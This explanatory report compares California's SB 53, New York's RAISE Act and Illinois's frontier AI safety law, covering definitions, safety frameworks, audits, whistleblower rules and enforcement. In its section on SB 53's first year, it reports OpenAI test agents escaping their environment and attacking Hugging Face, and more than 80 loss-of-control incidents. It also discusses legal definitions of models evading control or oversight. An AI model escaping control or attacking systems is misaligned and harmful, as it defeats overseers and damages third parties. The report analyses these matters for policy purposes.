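# How US State Laws on Frontier AI Safety Overlap and Interact

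## What the state laws regulate and the terms they share

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on the safety of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Each law requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a plan for keeping these models from contributing to a catastrophe, and to report certain serious incidents to the state. Congress has passed no such law. As of September 2026, it had not enacted any comprehensive AI framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

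The three laws are similar because legislators copied from one another. California went first, New York rewrote its law to match California's, and Illinois built on both. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), an alert from the law firm DLA Piper, describes the three as "very similar" in scope and substance, with the prominent exception that only Illinois requires an outside audit.

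| State | Law | Governor signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Public Act 104-0538) | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

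### How the three laws came about

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, grew out of the failure of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and then commissioned a study from a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out principles for lawmakers in the spirit of "trust but verify", without taking a side on any particular bill. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation.

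New York's law has a more confusing history. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported, but on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Her memorandum objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". New York governors often sign bills on these terms, and the agreed changes follow in a separate bill of "chapter amendments". Hochul signed those on 27 March 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as aligning the act with California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its amended form, goes further than most amendments by repealing the 2025 text and replacing it with a new article, so older descriptions of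 the act often cover provisions that no longer exist.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, and it takes effect in two stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the whistleblower protections and the duty to file a disclosure statement with the state begin on 1 January 2027, while the safety framework and audit requirements begin in 2028. The statute sets no later date for transparency reports or incident reports, so those requirements also begin in 2027. The extra year probably matters little for the framework, because California already requires the same document from any company large enough to fall under the Illinois rule.

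### Models and the computing behind them

All three laws start from the term "foundation model", which means a model that the developer trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and made adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This definition covers the language model behind a general chatbot but not a program that only reads X-rays.

Such a model consists largely of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. When a user types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, step by step, to produce an answer. Training finds good values for the weights. The computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Anyone who copies the finished weights effectively has the model,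 so the laws require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering.

All three statutes define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations in total (a one followed by 26 zeros), with each addition or multiplication counting as one operation. One chip performing a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a model that begins below the threshold can cross it later. The threshold is an imperfect proxy for capability, since a capable model can fall below it.

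### Two classes of developer

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, counts the computing that a developer "intends to use", and New York's law uses the same words. A company can therefore become a frontier developer months before it has a finished model. Illinois's law omits the reference to intention but still covers anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model.

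A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. The revenue need not come from AI, so a small laboratory in a corporate group above the threshold counts as large.

Most of the duties fall on large developers. Only they must have a safety framework, summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in each transparency report, and send the state periodic summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. Frontier developers with less revenue must still publish a basic transparency report at each release, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents, a term that covers four kinds of serious event,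 and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 makes the revenue figure a condition only for its heavier duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, instead treats it as a condition for any coverage under the law.

### The companies the laws plausibly reach

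In 2027, New York and Illinois will begin publishing official lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. Until then, identifying large frontier developers depends on estimates of training computation, which developers seldom disclose.

The main estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks notable models. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Around fifteen others were between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that California's and New York's laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI.

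That is probably too narrow. An outside list of known models can miss one that a company has begun to train but not released, and such a model is enough to make the company a frontier developer. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the firms that the Illinois law binds. If that is right, Anthropic has trained or begun to train at least one model past the threshold, although Epoch AI's May list had none from the company. Google and Meta exceed the revenue figure many times over, so their status depends on how much computing they have used in training. The case is strongest for OpenAI and xAI and plausible for Anthropic, Google and Meta.

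The group is small on any of these readings. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), it includes "only a few companies" for now, but the number could rise rapidly by 2030. Few of them could sensibly avoid the three states, because lawmakers estimate that these account for roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois).

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The laws leave most harms from AI alone. They concern catastrophic risk, which all three define in nearly the same words: a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute either to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

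- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

To count as a catastrophic risk, a harm must be large enough and must arise by one of the listed routes. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, could do great damage without meeting this definition, because there is no single incident and no listed route. The second route also seems to exclude a billion-dollar cyberattack in which criminals used a model as a tool and directed it at every step, since humans were overseeing the model throughout.

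Three exclusions further narrow the definition of catastrophic risk. The first covers information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This excludes information found in a published textbook, but not information available only from another company's chatbot. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, and the third covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price also does not count towards the $1 billion threshold.

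Much of this narrowing happened while SB 53 was moving through the legislature. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the changes, which include excluding public information and federal activity and merging a separate term, "dangerous capabilities", into "catastrophic risk". But CSIS found that the final text also lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50, which broadened the definition. It is still much narrower than the European Union's rules for the same kind of model, which also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

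New York and Illinois adopted the finished definition, and the remaining differences in vocabulary are slight, though one could matter to researchers. A developer must provide a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, meaning it makes the model available to third parties. California and New York exempt access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds "researching" to that exemption, so a company that gives academics access to an unreleased model for study is more clearly exempt in Illinois than in the other two states.

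### Publishing, testing and auditing

The three laws are hard to understand without distinguishing "audit", "evaluation" and "transparency", which people often use interchangeably. A company's safety framework might state that before each release its staff will test whether the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that if the model scores above a certain level, the company will add filters before anyone outside can use it.

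Putting that text on a website is disclosure. Running the pathogen test is model evaluation, and its result describes the model. A compliance audit checks whether the company ran the test before the release and added the filters when the score required them. A company can pass such an audit with a dangerous model if its framework required too little, or fail one with a harmless model because somebody skipped a step.

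All three laws require disclosure but are much looser on evaluation. A framework must describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities and how it uses outside parties to do so, and a large developer's transparency report must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. No statute prescribes a particular test, sets a passing score, or requires a developer to allow outside testing. Only Illinois requires a compliance audit.

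The Illinois law requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". An auditor may well need to read test records to judge compliance, but the section does not require the auditor to test the model. Descriptions of the law make this unclear. DLA Piper refers to "third-party audits" of AI models, the Washington Examiner refers to "independent inspections of AI systems", and CSIS discusses the requirement under the heading of third-party evaluations.

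### Why a self-written document is hard to verify

The laws hold a developer to commitments that it writes itself. The developer chooses the thresholds at which a capability becomes worrying, the tests that measure it and the safeguards that follow. The state can act if the developer breaks these commitments, which gives the developer a reason to promise less or to promise vaguely. For example, it is much easier to catch a developer breaking the commitment "we test every model for biological risk before release" than "we consider biological risk where appropriate".

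Even a precise promise is hard for outsiders to verify, because the company holds the test results, the internal emails and the minutes of the release decision. The public sees the published framework and a summary for each model, and the developer may redact both to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The laws forbid materially false statements about whether a developer follows its framework, except those made reasonably and in good faith. An official who suspects a false statement still needs a way to check whether it is false.

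California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient". Making the frameworks compulsory addresses companies that published too little, but it does less about a company whose framework reads well but whose staff don't follow it. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on risk mitigation for the EU's code of practice, has insisted in the European debate that companies should not "grade their own homework". In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to require companies to retain an outside evaluator, but they removed the requirement before the final vote.

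## California's SB 53: developers must publish and follow a safety framework

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required frontier companies to assess whether their models could kill large numbers of people or disable vital public systems, and to bring in outside auditors every year, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Legislators removed a similar provision, for an outside evaluator, from SB 53. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's yearly audits and shutdown requirement, and relies instead on the safety framework that each large developer writes for itself.

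### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom in 2024 that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", Mission Local reports. Newsom gave different reasons in his veto message, which the Kiowa County Press quotes. He objected to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems and warned that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, records a related criticism. If nobody could update the bill's threshold, it might come to cover routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

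In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* offered a different approach, "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains how this principle applies to SB 53. The state trusts companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

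SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It gives the state some new information, but it does not create inspectors or give any agency the right to test a model. Wiener's office also stressed, in a press release on the California State Senate website, that the bill does "not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

Critics thought the bill had lost too much. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that the bill traded away safety and liability provisions. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

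The final law partly addresses the complaint about fixed thresholds. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature must still vote on any change.

### The ten subjects of a safety framework

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to describe in its safety framework how it approaches ten subjects:

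1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
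5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. organizing internal governance so that staff carry out all of this;
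10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

Items 2 to 4 are the core of the document. Suppose a company decides that a model becomes worrying once it can find and exploit flaws in well-defended software without help. The company must describe how it tests for that ability, what it does if a model has it, and how the test results affect the decision to release the model. Most of the other items concern who does this work and how the company keeps it up to date.

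The tenth item extends the framework to models the public never sees. A company may use a new model for months to write code or run experiments before selling access to it, and a model that escaped its controls during that time could do harm before any release.

The statute does not specify what the answers must be. According to a committee analysis for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", and developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could probably satisfy item 5 by writing that it does not use third parties. An equivalent answer to item 2 would be harder to give, because the statute's wording implies that the developer has thresholds of some kind.

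A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification is useful because a developer that weakens a safeguard has to explain why in public. But the 30 days seem to run from the modification, so a developer could perhaps relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule, and publish the change a few weeks later. The statute does not settle whether this is allowed, and a court might reject it because the developer also has a standing duty to publish the framework that applies to its models.

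### Transparency reports and summaries of internal risk

Unlike the framework, which describes a company's general practices, the transparency report covers a single model. The developer must publish the report before or when deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must publish the basic report, which includes a way to contact the company, the kinds of output the model produces and any general restrictions on its use.

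Large developers must also include the results of their risk assessments in their reports and describe the other steps they took under the framework. Many companies already release new models with a "system card", a long document on the model's abilities and test results, and the law lets them put the required information there.

The developer has some control over when it must publish a new report, because it describes in item 6 of its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require one. Companies update their models often, so a developer that sets a high threshold could make a series of moderate changes without publishing another report.

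A developer does not need to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because it has not deployed the model. Instead, the law requires a large developer to privately send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the Office in writing. Because the requirement covers "any" assessment, a company that made none would have nothing to summarize, although it would have to reconcile that with what it had written under item 10.

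These summaries are confidential. The law exempts them, along with incident reports and whistleblower reports, from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. The public therefore can't see the information about unreleased models, but companies must publish their frameworks and their reports on released ones. Wiener's office contrasted these publication requirements with the European Union's AI Act, under which companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency.

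### False statements and redactions

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars large developers from making misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks. Both rules apply beyond the documents that the law requires, so a misleading statement in a blog post or an interview could break them. Both exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

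A company can also redact its published documents without anyone's approval. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later compare it with the public version.

### Whistleblower protection

A company's employees are best placed to notice a broken commitment, since the company holds nearly all the evidence. SB 53 adds a chapter to California's Labor Code that protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish covered employees for reporting information, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it, if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows either a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or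 safety from a catastrophic risk.

The protection covers reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with the company's officers and directors at least quarterly, except those whom a report accuses.

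The rules favor the employee in court. Suppose a safety researcher loses her job after writing to the Attorney General. She must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

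This chapter is also broader than the rest of the act in that it refers to foundation models generally. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report concerns about a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The main criticism of SB 53's whistleblower protections is about which employees they cover. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An engineer who trains models but isn't responsible for incident risk would probably not be covered.

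California's general whistleblower statute still protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves it. But the statute does not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. That could happen fairly often under SB 53, which lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

### How a published promise becomes enforceable

Brookings, a think tank, describes California as choosing transparency and disclosure over "control or capability restrictions" for frontier models, in the belief that disclosure can supply the information that later policy will need. Most safety regulation sets a limit, such as how much of a pollutant a factory may release, and an inspector measures it. California has not set such a limit for frontier models, partly because nobody has agreed on what it should be or how to measure it.

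SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement, publish and "comply with" its own safety framework. The duty to comply gives the law its force, because a developer that fails to follow its framework can be penalized, as it can for failing to publish a required document, making a forbidden statement or failing to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

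To win such a case, the Attorney General would have to show that the company broke a commitment in its framework, but not that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed. A company that took a serious risk its framework allowed would not have broken this duty.

Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked damage to its reputation and perhaps a claim under general consumer-protection law. SB 53 made that framework binding without the state writing any of it. The duty to comply has no good-faith exception, unlike the ban on misleading statements. A developer that sincerely misread its own commitment might therefore be liable for breaking it but not for misleading the public.

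The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that released a frontier model without the basic transparency report would breach the act, but the penalty section does not cover such developers.

### The first year in force

It is hard to tell which companies have published a framework that satisfies SB 53. Each company posts the document on its own website and does not have to file it with the state, and the law does not provide for an official list of the developers it covers. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. She was describing how little the legislature knew, and did not accuse any particular company.

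OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the one that has faced a public complaint under SB 53. It sorts models into risk categories and attaches safeguards to them, so an outsider can look up which safeguards a "high" cybersecurity rating triggers. This is considerably more specific than SB 53 requires.

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has set up an online portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where developers submit incident reports and summaries of internal risk. Members of the public can also report incidents there. The number of submissions is not public. Starting 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report of anonymized, combined incident information, and the Attorney General must publish a similar report on whistleblowers.

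In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Office decided that it had nothing to act on, its most visible decision so far. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Later in August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, The Next Web reports.

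Attorney General Rob Bonta went further, though he relied mainly on other laws. In September he opened a formal investigation into the attack, and at the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reported that Bonta was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

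Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards, in the words of the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI said in August that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

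Xinhua lists California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance as the legal grounds and does not mention SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, with a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It also lets the state seek court orders, restitution and the surrender of profits, while SB 53 allows only civil penalties against a developer that breaks its safety duties.

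SB 53 does not bar such a suit, because it preserves rights and remedies under other laws. A breach of SB 53 might serve as the "unlawful" practice in an unfair competition claim. Still, the first major state case over frontier AI safety seems to rest largely on laws that California could have used before SB 53.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The closest thing to a test of SB 53's central mechanism came within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework.

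OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework, which had been a violation of state law since January.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It argued that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI cited proxy evaluations and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety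 Advisory Group, to maintain that GPT-5.3-Codex did not show long-range autonomy.

Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. An analysis for the California Legislature lists Encode among SB 53's sponsors. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. It also questioned the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies while it developed better tests.

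That last argument is the strongest against OpenAI. If a company can explain what its framework means in the same document that announces a release, it can interpret the framework to suit the model. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a published justification for any material modification, but OpenAI says it clarified the text and did not modify it. A court would have to decide what the original words meant. It might also have to decide whether the framework duty covered this model, since GPT-4.5 was the only OpenAI model above 10^26 operations on Epoch AI's list in May 2026. OpenAI's reply, as Nolan reports it, did not raise that point.

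No court seems likely to decide these questions soon. The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public finding, penalty or settlement appears to have followed, and OpenAI still denies the allegation. The November lawsuit, as Xinhua describes it, centers on the Hugging Face attack.

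### Whether a company can comply by promising little

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He pointed out that a company may adopt any plan it chooses and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. Johnston was criticizing OpenAI, but his point is also an objection to the law, because cautious lawyers will advise companies that set their own requirements to keep them weak.

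The Codex dispute gives companies a reason to take that advice, and SB 53 offers no separate reward for precise commitments. OpenAI was open to the complaint because its framework tied a named category to particular safeguards. If the framework had promised only "appropriate" measures, the Midas Project would have had little to cite.

SB 53 puts some limits on how little a company can promise. The framework must describe the company's approach to all ten subjects, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company fails to publish "a compliant document". He could argue that a page of generalities does not describe an approach. A company that had already published detailed commitments would also have to justify publicly any material retreat from them. Nor could a company safely publish a thin framework while boasting elsewhere about its rigorous testing, because the ban on misleading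 statements covers those claims too.

These limits depend on how California applies the law. Ziosi and colleagues list several early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years, including how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the rules should cover, and how to triage information about incidents. But SB 53 gives no agency an express power to write detailed rules on what a framework must contain. More detail would have to come from informal guidance, the Attorney General's view of what counts as compliant, or a new law.

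One of the study's writers has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group is at OpenAI. They are well informed, but their employers will make these choices or be affected by them.

Defenders of SB 53 can also reply that Johnston judges the law by the wrong aim. Ziosi and colleagues present the law as a way out of a dilemma between acting too early, which may lock in bad rules, and waiting, which may leave people exposed. The law is supposed to produce evidence for later policy, and even a weak framework provides some, because legislators can see which companies promised little and respond. The legislature said that it intended "to create more transparency", and that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

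This argument reasonably defends SB 53 as a first step, but it explains less convincingly how the law protects anyone in the meantime, and it assumes that the published evidence is reliable. The state received OpenAI's figure of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents through an investigation after a public attack. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government.

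## New York's RAISE Act: what was copied from California and what was not

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores began work on New York's RAISE Act before California had a frontier AI law. Gounardes introduced the bill in March 2025, six months before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, and both chambers passed it on 12 June, according to the bill history in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025). That version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. The act that takes effect on 1 January 2027 has no such ban, because Governor Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature replace its text with one based on California's.

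### The bill that passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the final print of the June bill. The bill applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A model counted as "frontier" only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The bill also covered distilled models, which a developer trains on the outputs of a larger model, if the computing for them cost more than $5 million.

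The amendment replaced these cost thresholds with California's test of $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the change as narrowing the group with the heaviest duties. It does remove a start-up that has spent $150 million on training but earns little, which now has only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer. But it also adds a company that exceeds the revenue threshold and trains a model past 10^26 operations for $60 million, because the final law counts that model as frontier and the June bill would not have. There will be more such models as computing gets cheaper.

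The June bill's central provision was the release ban, under which large developers could not deploy any frontier model whose deployment posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in one of several listed ways similar to those in California's law. "Deploy" included a company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban would have covered some models that were never released to the public. The bill also required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

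Under the June bill, the Attorney General could have argued that a release was too dangerous even if the company had fully followed its own safety document. Under SB 53, and now under New York's law, the state's attorney general is mostly limited to holding the company to what it wrote. The June bill therefore addressed the complaint that companies can comply with SB 53 by promising little.

The ban's weakness was that it did not define "unreasonable". Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the Attorney General "extraordinary discretion" to decide what the word meant. Courts routinely judge reasonableness in negligence cases, but they can usually draw on a long record of comparable accidents, and frontier AI has few. Hochul similarly complained that the bill lacked specificity. The legislature could have addressed her complaint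 by defining the term, but it dropped the ban instead, which Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls perhaps the most significant of the changes.

### How the governor rewrote a bill that had already passed

MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that, by longstanding custom, New York's legislature does not send a bill to the governor until the governor asks for it. A controversial bill may wait until the end of the year. By then the legislature has usually adjourned, and a bill the governor ignores dies by "pocket veto", so sponsors have good reason to bargain.

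In a chapter amendment deal, the governor signs the bill as passed, and legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill that changes it. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) notes that the second bill has its own number and that the promise, as far as the group knows, "depends on a handshake". Governors once used these deals mainly for small technical corrections. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) reported that governors now use them to extract major policy concessions in secret talks, and that Hochul has done so more than any governor before her.

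The legislature delivered the RAISE Act to Hochul on 9 December 2025, and she signed it ten days later. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations by proposing SB 53 almost word for word, and that legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. These probably include the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which was already in the June bill, and some of the provisions that have no counterpart in California.

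Technology companies had pressed for a weaker bill. Gounardes's office said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that the act had passed "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Leading the Future, a political committee opposed to such laws, planned to campaign against Bores in his run for Congress. The industry's response became more favorable once the text matched California's. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy", and Andrews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support, although OpenAI still preferred a single federal standard.

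The June text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after becoming law. The second chamber passed the amendment on 11 March, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). By those dates, the two-step procedure left the stricter June text, including its release ban, in force for eight days. The amendment moved the start date to 2027, so this probably has no practical consequence.

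### The final text beside SB 53

| | June 2025 bill | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $100 million in total training costs | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as New York |
| Ban on risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
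| Court orders against a developer | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | No | No | Yes |
| Registration and cost share | No | Yes | No |
| General rulemaking power | No | Yes | No |

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists court orders among New York's remedies, but it is based on an Assembly version of the amendment. The Senate bill that Hochul signed provides only for monetary penalties.

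New York's legislators even copied California's preamble. New York's closing finding, on transparency and due care, repeats the one in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) with "but" changed to "and". The legislators also kept the definition of catastrophic risk, the ten subjects of the safety framework and the contents of the transparency report nearly unchanged, along with the gap in enforcement against smaller companies. The law firm Davis Polk points out that New York bars every frontier developer from misleading the public about catastrophic risk but provides no penalty for those below the revenue threshold.

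New York made a small change to the wording of California's framework clause that may matter. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no substantive difference, or at most suggests that the state expects working procedures. The addition of "in detail" seems more important. A company that wrote one sentence on how it uses outside evaluators could argue in California that it had described its approach. In New York, the Attorney General could reply that one sentence is not detail, and seek a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document. A company will probably publish one framework for the whole country, so New York's wording could raise the standard of the document that Californians read.

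New York also gives the state more say over when developers submit their confidential summaries of risk from internal use. A developer in either state can propose a schedule other than quarterly, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

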